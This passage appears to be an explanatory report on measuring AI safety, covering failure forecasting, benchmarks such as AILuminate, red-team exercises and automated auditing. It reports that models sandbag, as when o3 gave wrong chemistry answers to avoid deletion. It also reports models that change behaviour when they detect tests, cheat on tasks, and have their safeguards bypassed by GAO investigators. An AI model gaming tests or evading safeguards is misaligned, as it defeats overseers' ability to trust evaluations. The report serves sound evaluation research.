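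Suppose testers have collected 200 failures and sorted them by kind, and 30 of the kinds contain exactly one failure. A failure that arrived after the other 199 would be of a new kind only if none of them shared its kind, and that is true of 30 of the 200. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is therefore 30/200, or 15%. If every kind had turned up at least twice, the estimate would be zero, and more searching of the same sort would probably find mostly repeats.

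With 200 findings, the 15% estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a mathematical limit on the estimate's error, which holds if the findings are independent draws from the same source. At 95% confidence, the true chance is within about 36 percentage points of the estimate, so it could be anywhere from zero to 51%. That is the worst case, and the real error will often be smaller. With 20,000 findings, the margin shrinks to under four points.

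Testers can easily break the assumption of independence. If a tester finds a trick and repeats it 50 times, the duplicates make the search look more complete than it is. The estimate also depends on the taxonomy, because sorting wrong doses by medicine produces more kinds with a single case than grouping them all under "wrong dose". It doesn't measure how serious the unseen kinds are. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to deployed machine-learning systems by counting situations with too few examples to rely on, as well as those with none. That seems closer to what a deployer needs, since one successful test of an unusual situation is weak evidence that the system can handle it.

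### Forecasting the worst query

Some failures may happen only once in millions of queries, too rarely for testers to wait for them to appear. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to forecast such failures from a small test in which none occurs. A model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so a query that it refuses once might produce the bad behaviour on the ten-thousandth try. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability, p. It measures how close each query came to causing a failure, even if none did.

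The method has four steps:

1. Estimate p for each test query, either by sampling many replies or by calculating the probability of one particular harmful reply from the model's own numbers.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of S, the fraction of queries that score higher than that. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, suggests that under fairly general conditions the points at this end lie near a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
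4. Extend the line. The score that one query in n exceeds is −(ln n + b)/a.

Suppose, for illustration, that one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of getting harmful instructions out of the model, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. The tester would almost certainly see no failure. But on this scale, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p, where p is the worst query's chance of getting harmful instructions, by the same factor, here two-thirds. The worst query in 10,000 would then get them about 0.2% of the time, the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%, and the worst in a million about 6.5%.

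Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst query in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was still about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been much further off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of about 250-fold. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones because they falsely reassure people.

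Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but isn't quite what people worry about. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled full replies and checked them for a key term. They picked cases where no test query produced the term more than half the time but some query in the larger set did. The method predicted this in 75% of those cases.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast can fail if the line bends beyond the test data, or if the test lacks the kind of query that causes the worst failures. In their example, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained no such attack, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one, so the line described only the milder prompts.

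That example was chosen to be hard for the method, but the same problem appeared with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts labeled "toxic" that people had sent to a public chatbot, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. They suggest training models to make their failures easier to forecast. In a small model, this training cut the squared error on these prompts by a factor of about three.

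Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when use changes after the test, or when attackers adapt to the model. They also never forecast more than about a thousandfold beyond their test data. A forecast from 12,000 test prompts to one day's 10 million conversations is just inside that range, but a year of conversations at that rate is about 300,000 times the size of the test.

Another approach is to make failures more common and then correct the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by creating an unsafe version of the model, sampling its replies, and weighting them by how likely the original model was to give them. For a given query, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. This method doesn't rely on the straight line, but Schwarzer and Niekum warn that provoking severe failures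 on purpose may itself be dangerous. It also doesn't predict which queries people will send. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the chance of extreme resource use in twelve models and found that the estimates varied substantially with the assumed mix of prompts.

### Starting with the harms that everyone condemns

Evaluators can't test for everything, and there is a good case for starting with harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as help with chemical weapons or sexual material involving children. Many of these harms are grave, and developers in different countries can share the tests. Violation rates are also easier to interpret for these harms, because they depend less on who did the grading.

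*DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harms to disabled people, gives some support to that last point. Its annotators agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping. Their agreement was only 0.18 on erasure (replies that leave disabled people out) and 0.09 on pity, where 1 is perfect agreement. A violation rate for pity would therefore depend heavily on which annotators graded the replies.

The objection is that contested harms then go unmeasured, and the same benchmark suggests there could be many of them. When two annotators agreed about a reply, they called it harmful 17.5% of the time. They disagreed about another 143 replies, and a fifth rater judged 57 of those (40%) harmful. Dropping the disputed replies would have removed nearly half of all the harmful ones. This rests on one person's judgments, but it is a reason not to treat disagreement as a sign that little is wrong. The annotators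 agreed little about replies in the erasure category, but it was among the categories whose prompts they rated most harmful. Each annotator's highest ratings also tended to match their own experience of disability, so a panel without that experience might have missed some of the harms.

What people can agree on also depends on who takes part. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension during negotiations over the EU's Code of Practice about whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to risks such as those to fundamental rights. The Code of July 2025 acknowledges both, but its list of specified risks has four entries: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Fundamental rights hardly appear in it. A developer that follows the list has a stronger reason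 to pay for tests of weapons knowledge than for tests of discrimination.

It still seems reasonable to test for the agreed harms first, as long as nobody presents the result as a measure of harm in general. Contested harms need a different kind of report, because a single violation rate would hide the disagreement. If the pharmacy's chatbot tells a wheelchair user how brave they are for going shopping, an evaluator could report separately the percentage of disabled raters and of other raters who objected. The pharmacy would then have to decide whose view should count for more, even if the evaluator tested more prompts.

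## Standardised safety benchmarks for models

A safety benchmark for a whole industry needs one set of rules for what counts as a harmful answer, although a single business, such as a pharmacy, can set its own. MLCommons, a nonprofit association that began by measuring the speed of AI systems, wrote such rules for AILuminate, a safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots. Anyone could join the working group, which chose the hazards by consensus. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version. Its many co-authors include employees of Google and Meta, whose models the benchmark grades, so the benchmark is partly the industry's own test, although no single developer sets the rules.

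### From hazard to verdict

AILuminate covers twelve categories of hazard. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Five are non-physical: non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, and violations of privacy and of intellectual property. The last two depend on context: sexual content and specialised advice (on health, law, finance or elections). Organisations applying the rules can leave these two out where they aren't relevant.

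Three suppliers wrote the prompts. MLCommons randomly divided 24,000 of them, all in English, into a practice set and an official set, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. Developers can use the practice set to look for faults. MLCommons published a tenth of it and supplied the rest on request, but it keeps the official set secret so that nobody can train a model on it. It also holds prompts in reserve, which it can swap in to check whether models have adapted too closely to the old ones.

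The prompts imitate two kinds of malicious or vulnerable user. A naive user asks outright how to make a bomb, while a knowledgeable user adds a simple pretext, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. The prompts don't imitate expert attackers, who study each refusal and try again. Fifteen volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism, at most 750 prompts in four languages, so most of the collection wasn't checked for realism.

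The chatbot under test gets one prompt at a time and gives one reply. A group of language models then judges whether the reply breaks the rules, and people rate a small share of the replies to check the judges. Using several judges reduces the risk that one of them favours models from its own developer. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the judges must be better at spotting violations than the chatbot is at avoiding them, but argue that this is achievable because the judges only have to handle a known set of prompts. MLCommons doesn't disclose which models it uses as judges, because a developer could install the same ones as a filter and get a perfect score with an imperfect chatbot. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring the judges' errors.

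The judging rules are fairly lenient. Graders treat a truly ambiguous reply as harmless and generally allow information that anyone could find with a search engine, as well as fiction in which a character encourages a crime. For specialised advice, graders must ignore accuracy. A reply passes if it contains a disclaimer, and fails if it gives advice without one or calls something dangerous completely safe.

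Under this rule, the pharmacy's chatbot passes if it recommends three times the right dose of paracetamol and adds "please consult a pharmacist", but fails if it gives the right dose with no disclaimer. Graders need no medical training to apply the rule consistently. But the violation rate for "specialised advice" then mostly counts missing disclaimers, so the pharmacy would learn almost nothing from it about wrong doses.

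### From a violation rate to a grade

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains AILuminate's five grades: Poor, Fair, Good, Very Good and Excellent. All but the top grade depend on a comparison with a reference system. MLCommons builds this reference by combining the results of the two "accessible" models that do best on the benchmark. Accessible models are those that anyone can download and that have fewer than 15 billion parameters (weights).

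Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the reference system breaks the rules on 6% of the 12,000 official prompts, or 720 of them. The boundaries then fall as follows:

| Grade | Rule | Violations out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.1% of replies | 0 to 11 |
| Very Good | less than half the reference rate | 12 to 359 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 360 to 1,080 |
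| Fair | more than 1.5 times the reference rate | 1,081 to 2,160 |
| Poor | more than 3 times the reference rate | 2,161 or more |

A chatbot with a violation rate of 5% has 600 violations, 0.83 times the reference, and is graded Good. If MLCommons later adopted a better reference system with a rate of 3%, the same chatbot would have 1.67 times as many violations as the reference and drop to Fair. With a reference rate of 1.5%, it would be graded Poor, though it would be no more dangerous than before. A grade is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which reference MLCommons used, and a developer whose grade improves may not have reduced its violations.

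The bands are also wide, so in this example one Very Good system could have 30 times as many violations as another. An overall grade can hide a failure concentrated in one hazard. A chatbot that gave harmful replies to 300 of the 1,000 prompts on suicide and self-harm, and to no others, would have an overall rate of 2.5% and a grade of Very Good. MLCommons also grades each hazard separately, and a deployer should read those grades first.

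An Excellent grade for a single hazard is hard to establish with 1,000 prompts. The grade requires a violation rate below 0.1%, so the model must produce no violations. By the rule of three, even that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.3%, three times the limit.

MLCommons acknowledges much of this. It warns that the benchmark has "substantial uncertainty" from the choice of prompts, the judges' errors and the variation in a chatbot's replies to the same prompt. It also states that its prompts are artificial and that a good grade means low risk relative to the reference, not an absence of risk. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which grew out of the same work, collects problems that AILuminate's makers found in the benchmark and its predecessor, including some that were still unfixed, because such problems can give people a false sense of safety.

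### Results with and without attacks

MLCommons' results page for version 1.0 lists 15 systems, all of them now old. None received an Excellent rating. Four were Very Good (including Claude 3.5 Sonnet), eight were Good (including GPT-4o), two were Fair and one was Poor.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field from the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes these as results under "normal use". Every AILuminate prompt comes from an imagined user who is malicious or vulnerable, so "normal" means only that the user doesn't try anything elaborate, and the results don't show what happens when ordinary people ask ordinary questions.

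MLCommons has also released a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It uses the same hazards, judges and grading as AILuminate, and measures how far a system's score drops when prompts include jailbreaks. One version uses text alone and another adds images. According to Stanford HAI, most systems were rated Good or Very Good before the attacks, and nearly all scored lower under attack, some by a full grade or more.

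The direction of that result is unsurprising, and the draft doesn't help a buyer much. MLCommons focused on models that anyone can download, and it replaced their names with numbers, which is its policy for unfinished benchmarks. A pharmacy can learn from the draft that a model graded Good may not perform at that level under attack, but not which model would resist attacks best.

MLCommons offers the safety benchmark in English and French. It also lists Chinese, but elsewhere describes Chinese and Hindi as still in development. Suppliers could produce the prompts in other languages partly by machine translation, with people revising the result. The first version applied the same rules everywhere, so it could compare a chatbot's French and English replies but would miss harms that depend on local law or custom.

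The safety and jailbreak benchmarks both test what a chatbot writes. Neither tests an agent with tools and a long task, so a good grade is no evidence that the same model would refrain from deleting a customer's records. The safety benchmark also leaves out hazards that appear only in longer conversations or after repeated contact, and MLCommons includes bias among these.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

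Like AIR-BENCH Live, AILuminate rewards refusal, so a chatbot that refused every prompt would be rated Excellent. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, tried to avoid this in the Safety Index it launched on 1 December 2026. The index also gives credit for answering harmless requests of the same type (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026).

It combines five tests. Four are versions of the public tests FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The company built the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether a model's refusals hold under common attack techniques.

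FORTRESS and OR-Bench test for excessive caution in different ways. *FORTRESS* (2025) pairs each expert-written adversarial prompt about weapons, political violence, terrorism or crime with a harmless counterpart. A model that refuses both prompts has probably reacted to the topic rather than the danger. OR-Bench includes a large set of prompts that sound sensitive but deserve an answer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench*, a small release of the benchmark's data covering 26 models, classifies replies by searching for typical refusal phrases. This method takes little computation and is repeatable, but a reply could avoid those phrases and still be unhelpful.

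Artificial Analysis calculates the final score as a weighted mean of the two rates, with more weight on refusing harmful requests. If that rate counted twice as much, for example, a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones would score (2 × 95 + 80)/3 = 90. A model with the two rates reversed would score 85, although a plain mean would give both 87.5. The extra weight reflects a judgment that helping with these harms is worse than refusing a harmless request, which seems right for nerve gas. That judgment would be harder to defend for questions about medicine, where a refusal can hurt someone.

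The type of mean also affects the score. With the same weights, a model that refused everything would score 67 under an ordinary average but zero under a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either part is very low.

For now, the index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as help with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, self-harm and the abuse of children. It deliberately omits bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context. AILuminate includes hate, defamation and privacy, so a model could do well on one benchmark and badly on the other.

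The company tests commercial models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those include, but runs downloadable models on its own machines without any safety filter. This comparison is fair for its purpose, which is to imitate a motivated wrongdoer, who could download a model and leave the filter off. But a pharmacy that planned to run a downloadable model behind a good filter should expect its product to refuse more than the index suggests.

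### When a model recognises the test

A secret set of prompts protects a benchmark from models that have memorised the questions, but a model might still be able to tell a test from real use by other signs. This ability is called test recognition, or evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score may not reflect how it behaves with customers.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI's Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied part of the training of o3, a reasoning model. This part aimed at general ability and came before any safety training. On tests of whether o3 would behave well, the share of cases in which it wrote in its reasoning that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during this training. On ordinary tests of ability, that share stayed at zero.

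These figures cover only what the model wrote down. In one test that tempts a model to falsify safety logs, later training cut the share of cases in which the model reasoned about graders or monitors from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had become better behaved for good reasons or had stopped writing such thoughts down. In real use, they confirmed this kind of reasoning in only about 0.01% of a sample of coding conversations inside OpenAI and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies.

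Anthropic has looked inside its models as well as at their text. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test, and had let this shape a real choice, in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of the direction or size of the effect. Without that, readers can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both Chinese models, can also detect tests.

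A small experiment suggests how much a model's behaviour can change when the prompt mentions a benchmark. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task built to tempt it into cheating. When the prompt began with a sentence announcing a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour", the rate dropped to 7%. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

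This affects comparisons between models as well as their scores. The older model cheated 1.7 times as often as the newer one without the sentence and 7.6 times as often with it. The newer model cheated less both times, but an obvious test would have greatly exaggerated its lead. peralice did the work in a couple of days on a single task, chosen because the effect was likely to show there, and calls it very tentative.

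OpenAI's own experiments produced a less expected result, with tests making models look less safe than they were. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared tests with real use for six models working as agents on long tasks. In each case the agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models behaved less safely in the tests than in comparable real situations.

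Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the models were told about the test. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation made a large one. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, a commentary on the study, reports that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when told, correctly, that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 18% of the time when told that it was about prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. One plausible explanation is that a model told to think the test is about prompt injection treats a genuine warning as a planted instruction and ignores it.

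This seems to conflict with the result for Fable 5.2, which changed its behaviour after a sentence about a benchmark. The difference between the models may fully explain this, but the sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so it may have worked as a statement of purpose. In either case, evaluators need to know both whether a model recognises a test and what it infers the test is about. They could vary the stated purpose to measure how much the score depends on it.

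A model that recognises a test can also lower its score on purpose. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview for policymakers, describes a chemistry test in which o3 found a note that high-scoring models would be deleted, worked out the right answers and then submitted wrong ones. In a test of this kind, Schoen and Nitishinskaya recorded misbehaviour in 10.8% of the finished model's attempts. Even at that rate, such behaviour is a serious problem for any test meant to establish whether a model has a dangerous ability.

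OpenAI returned to the subject on 3 December 2026 with *How we measure alignment*, which discusses fixed tests alongside monitoring during training and use, and audits that search for misbehaviour. SEIKOURI reports OpenAI's finding that each new generation of its models recognises or suspects tests more often, so a setup realistic enough for one generation can look staged to the next. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) adds that inconsistent data or unrealistic replies from a tool can reveal to a model that it is being tested.

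None of these studies measured the effect on AILuminate or the Safety Index. It may be smaller there, because a model should refuse a blunt request for a bomb recipe whether or not the request is real. Agents on long tasks have more clues that they are being tested and more choices to make. But MLCommons itself says its prompts are artificial, and hiding them from developers doesn't make them look more natural to a model.

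### Safety scores and general ability

Test recognition is a new reason to doubt that a rising safety score means a safer model. Ren and colleagues gave an older one in *Safetywashing* (2024). They scored a large number of models for general capability, using ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and found that these scores were closely correlated with the models' scores on many safety benchmarks. A developer could therefore make a model more capable in the usual way and present the resulting rise in its "safety" scores as progress on safety, which is what the paper's title refers to.

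A safety benchmark can measure real gains in safety even when its scores correlate closely with general capability. A model that is better at medicine, for example, will probably recommend fewer dangerous doses. But such a benchmark adds little to what a buyer could learn from an ordinary leaderboard, and it can't show whether the developer's safety work achieved anything.

Later results suggest that the link between capability and safety scores depends on what a benchmark measures. In AILuminate's first results, Gemma 2 9b, a small model, was graded Very Good, while the far more capable GPT-4o was graded Good. The 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 got the same grade. Stanford HAI describes a comparison of 11 models by Cecchini and colleagues in which GPT-4 led on accuracy, but the small Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxic output, scoring 0.98 out of 1.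 Mistral 7B, which is the same size, scored 0.39. Whether a model refuses a request seems to depend more on what its developer trained it to refuse than on how capable it is.

That evidence is weak, since it comes from old models and, in AILuminate's case, from very broad grades. The newer benchmarks could even strengthen the link. Telling a harmful request from a harmless one that resembles it takes understanding, so a test that rewards refusing the first and answering the second may favour capable models more than a simple count of refusals did.

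HELM Safety, a suite of five tests of bias, harmful requests and excessive caution, gives most models from 2024 and 2025 scores between 0.90 and 0.98. Stanford HAI suggests that the suite may not be fine-grained enough to show meaningful differences between them.

### Choosing a model and estimating harm

A standard benchmark is most useful for controlled comparisons. MLCommons graded Mistral Large Good with a filter on its output and Fair without one. The prompts, judges and rules were the same in both tests, so the filter is the likely reason for the difference. (Stanford HAI gives the grades as Very Good and Good, but also reports the higher grade with the filter.) If each developer ran its own test, with its own questions and scoring, a buyer could not compare that result with a competitor's.

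Because of the same design, the violation rate doesn't measure how often a model causes harm in use. AILuminate has as many prompts about weapons as about health, law, finance and elections together, which can't be the mix that a pharmacy's customers send. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot runs on a model that violates the rules on 5% of the prompts, and customers have 50,000 conversations with it a month. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a request like those in the benchmark, the pharmacy can expect two or three violations a month. If one in 20 does, the pharmacy can expect 125. The benchmark doesn't show which estimate is closer to the truth, and neither would include a wrong dose that came with a disclaimer.

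## Red teaming and other searches for failures

Red teamers can choose each question in light of the last answer, whereas a benchmark's questions are fixed in advance. A pharmacist could put a few real cases to the chatbot, ask more wherever an answer looked odd, and probably find within an afternoon a wrong dose with a disclaimer attached.

### Who searches, and what they write down

Expert red teamers are specialists in security or in the subject at hand, and they often work for the developer or under contract to it. A toxicologist hired by the pharmacy for a week might discover that the chatbot misses a dangerous combination of two medicines. The toxicologist decides what counts as a finding, largely by professional judgment. Red teamers typically write an account of the failure and attach the conversation so that an engineer can reproduce it. The client decides who else may read the account.

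Participants in exercises open to the public have no such shared training, so the organisers must decide beforehand what counts as a failure. They usually hand out a list of risk categories, and participants submit conversations they think fit one. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, drew on 26 interviews and observation at three public events. They ask who gets to define problematic behaviour, and whether such events protect the public or merely use it as a resource.

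In automated auditing, one language model plays the user, the system under test replies, and another model checks the conversation for failures. A program can run thousands of these conversations overnight and save every word. The record is more complete than a human team's notes, but people might never read most of it.

### The Arlington exercise

In October 2024, Humane Intelligence and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organised a two-day exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Humane Intelligence is a nonprofit that runs public tests of AI, and NIST is the US government's measurement agency. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked for the nonprofit, describe the design in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, but refer to the agency only as an undisclosed government partner. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly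 kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, relaying an investigation by the magazine WIRED, identifies it as NIST.

The organisers chose the red teamers from the 30 top scorers in an online qualifier, part of NIST's ARIA pilot, which had enrolled 457 people. (The Decoder reports that around 40 were at the event.) Four companies supplied the targets, which included Meta's Llama model and Synthesia's avatar generator. Two teams tried to make these systems fail in six risk categories from a NIST framework, and also judged whether the framework was useful for red teaming. According to The Decoder, the teams found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards, and found some of the framework's categories too vague to apply.

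That count is hard to interpret. Different people might count two descriptions of the same weakness as one finding or two, and 139 minor faults could matter less than a single serious one. Recording how often the teams found each fault would also make it possible to estimate how many kinds of fault they had missed.

The teams' work produced a full report, but the government never published it. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One anonymous participant suspected political resistance to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had turned its attention to weapons of mass destruction. NIST and its parent department declined to comment.

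A participant's short note, *unofficial publication* (2025), apparently about the same exercise, confirms that the report was never published. It notes the date, January 2025, and invites readers to "draw your own conclusions". The evidence that the report exists and was not published is good, but the explanation for why comes from unnamed sources. A former NIST employee also told WIRED that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden, which suggests that the change of government may not be the whole explanation. In July 2025 the Trump administration's own AI action plan called for this kind of testing.

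Company representatives attended the exercise and could see their own products fail. A firm that had built a product on Llama had no such opportunity but needed the findings just as much.

### How the choice of people shapes the findings

Kennedy and colleagues argue that developers' in-house teams can't search widely enough for failures. They say these teams may know too much about the system, tend to favour the developer's categories of harm over those that users would name, and are often not diverse enough. Kennedy and colleagues organise public red teaming, so they have an interest in this argument, and they don't report a trial comparing in-house and public teams on the same system. But the argument is plausible, because people can only report a failure if they recognise it as one.

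A reply that insults an ethnic minority in an Asia-Pacific country might look harmless to a tester in California, even in a good translation. In late 2024, Humane Intelligence and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran a challenge on bias across nine countries and languages in the region. Kennedy and colleagues report that the challenge also yielded data for new benchmarks, so testers can check every later model for problems that a few participants noticed.

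Recruiting widely doesn't guarantee that the final team resembles the public. The Arlington teams came from volunteers who had already done best at making models break rules. Choosing people this way is sensible for finding many weaknesses in two days, but it is a poor way to learn what happens to a tired parent who isn't trying to break anything and would never think to report a confusing answer. The pharmacy might learn more from ten parents and a night-shift pharmacist than from ten security researchers, unless its main worry is someone stealing customers' records.

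The instructions given to red teamers affect which failures they find, as does the choice of people. The qualifier asked participants to produce as many violations as possible, which gave them a reason to look for easy failures and little reason to spend a whole day on a rare, serious one.

### Four covert tests by the Government Accountability Office

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, posed as ordinary users and tried to get attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, gives the results of the four tests, one for each chatbot. Two tests involved an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two involved an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.

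All four chatbots produced information that GAO judged feasible, each in less than 12 hours. Each also refused, removed text or suspended an account at some point, but the investigators got past these safeguards with techniques that GAO calls common. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but is concerned that the chatbots assembled it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months.

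According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the full report, GAO assigned the scenarios to the chatbots at random. It would stop a test as soon as a chatbot gave potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. The investigators began with prewritten prompts, which failed on all four chatbots, so a benchmark made up of those prompts would have given all four a perfect score. The investigators succeeded only after they started responding to what each chatbot wrote.

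GAO also checked the plans, which few red teams do. Its investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electricity companies, and visited some of the suggested places. Safety and time constraints kept them from verifying every step, and they built nothing. The plans contained mistakes. One proposed a convention centre for a date when it had no event. "Viable" here means that a person could probably carry out the plan, not that the attack would succeed.

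GAO has shown that a determined person without special access could get such material from each of these products in spring 2026, but one success per product doesn't show how reliably the same approach would work. If p is the chance that such a test succeeds on a given chatbot, a single success is unsurprising unless p is below 5%, so the approach might work once in 20 attempts or every time. Pooling the four tests narrows this range a little. If they were independent and had the same chance of success, the probability of four successes would be p⁴, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.47. Under those assumptions, investigators like these would probably succeed at least about half the time, given up to three working days for each attempt.

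The tests don't support a ranking, since all four chatbots failed and GAO did not reveal which product received which scenario. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), a machine-written comparison of news coverage, notes that GAO described the sample as not statistically significant. The tests also don't measure how much time a chatbot saves an attacker, because there was no comparison group working without one. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that all four companies told GAO their products had improved since the tests, but only new tests could confirm this.

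### Possible, but how often?

GAO obtained what it was looking for from ChatGPT, as it did from the other three systems. After the tests, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies to the investigators and, according to Brinsa, found only three (0.9%) that fell short of its current policy. Brinsa's explanation for the difference is that OpenAI graded single replies while GAO judged what the user had at the end of the conversation, and grading single replies can miss a failure that appears only in the whole conversation.

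The 0.9% violation rate doesn't estimate anything outside this test. The investigators decided what to ask, how often to repeat themselves and when to stop. The percentage would have fallen if they had spent another day on requests that ChatGPT always refused, and it might have reached 50% if they had found a weakness early and used it repeatedly, with no change in the product. A violation rate from a search depends mostly on how the searchers work. Estimating the rate in real use would also require knowing how often real users send similar messages, which red teamers can't observe.

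A larger test can have the same problem. In an investigation published in March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds planning violence and collected 720 replies from ten chatbots. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that eight of the ten gave help, two of them almost every time. With 18 scenarios and an average of 72 replies per chatbot, this is much better evidence than GAO's about differences between products. But the researchers wrote the scenarios, so the results don't show in what share of teenagers' conversations a chatbot helps plan violence.

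Effort is more useful to record. Other things being equal, a failure that takes an expert three days to find is less dangerous than one that a beginner finds in ten minutes. GAO's investigators needed under 12 hours for each chatbot, which is a rough measure of effort, although GAO warns that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Recording the searchers' hours and skills also makes a search that finds nothing easier to interpret. A month of fruitless searching by ten toxicologists is better evidence of safety than an afternoon of it by one intern, though neither proves that a system is safe.

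### Simulated users and automated judges

Petri, a tool that Anthropic released as open source in 2025, automates the search for failures. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. An "auditor" model then plays the user, invents documents and tool results, and adapts to the tested model's replies, so it can find behaviour that nobody had listed. A judge model scores each finished conversation on a set of qualities, such as deception, and picks out the ones that people should read. The judge may still overlook a strange new failure that fits none of those qualities.

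Studies of similar systems give some idea of how far to trust such a judge. *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark that also uses simulated users, had people recheck 50 automated verdicts without relying on the judge's own answer. Three versions of the judge agreed with them 88% to 90% of the time. With only 50 cases, an observed 90% is compatible with true agreement between about 79% and 96%. The people and the judge were also checking replies against stated requirements, which is easier than noticing an unexpected failure.

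Other judges do much worse. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small models with human raters and found correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34, where 1 would be perfect. The models' scores correlated better with each other, at 0.53, and both models were too generous on average. So when a second automated judge agrees with the first, it may just be making the same mistakes.

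Simulated users can also be unrealistic. Developers train language models to be helpful assistants, and a model playing a customer may still write like one. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), 30 people rated simulated requests for brevity, informality and how gradually they gave out information. The average rating rose from 2.23 to 3.77 out of 5 when the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to counter the bias. An automated judge's rankings correlated strongly with people's (0.80), but less so for informality (0.44), on which the people also agreed least with one another.

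This bias could hide the failure the pharmacy most needs to find. If a simulated parent gives the child's weight and the strength of the syrup in the first message, the test can't show whether the chatbot would have asked for them. *TurnFlow* reports better results: people rated its simulated users' messages 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness and marked only 4.1% as too complete. *TurnFlow* cautions that this doesn't show that a simulator reproduces the full range of what real users do; a simulated conversation could be believable even if few customers would have it.

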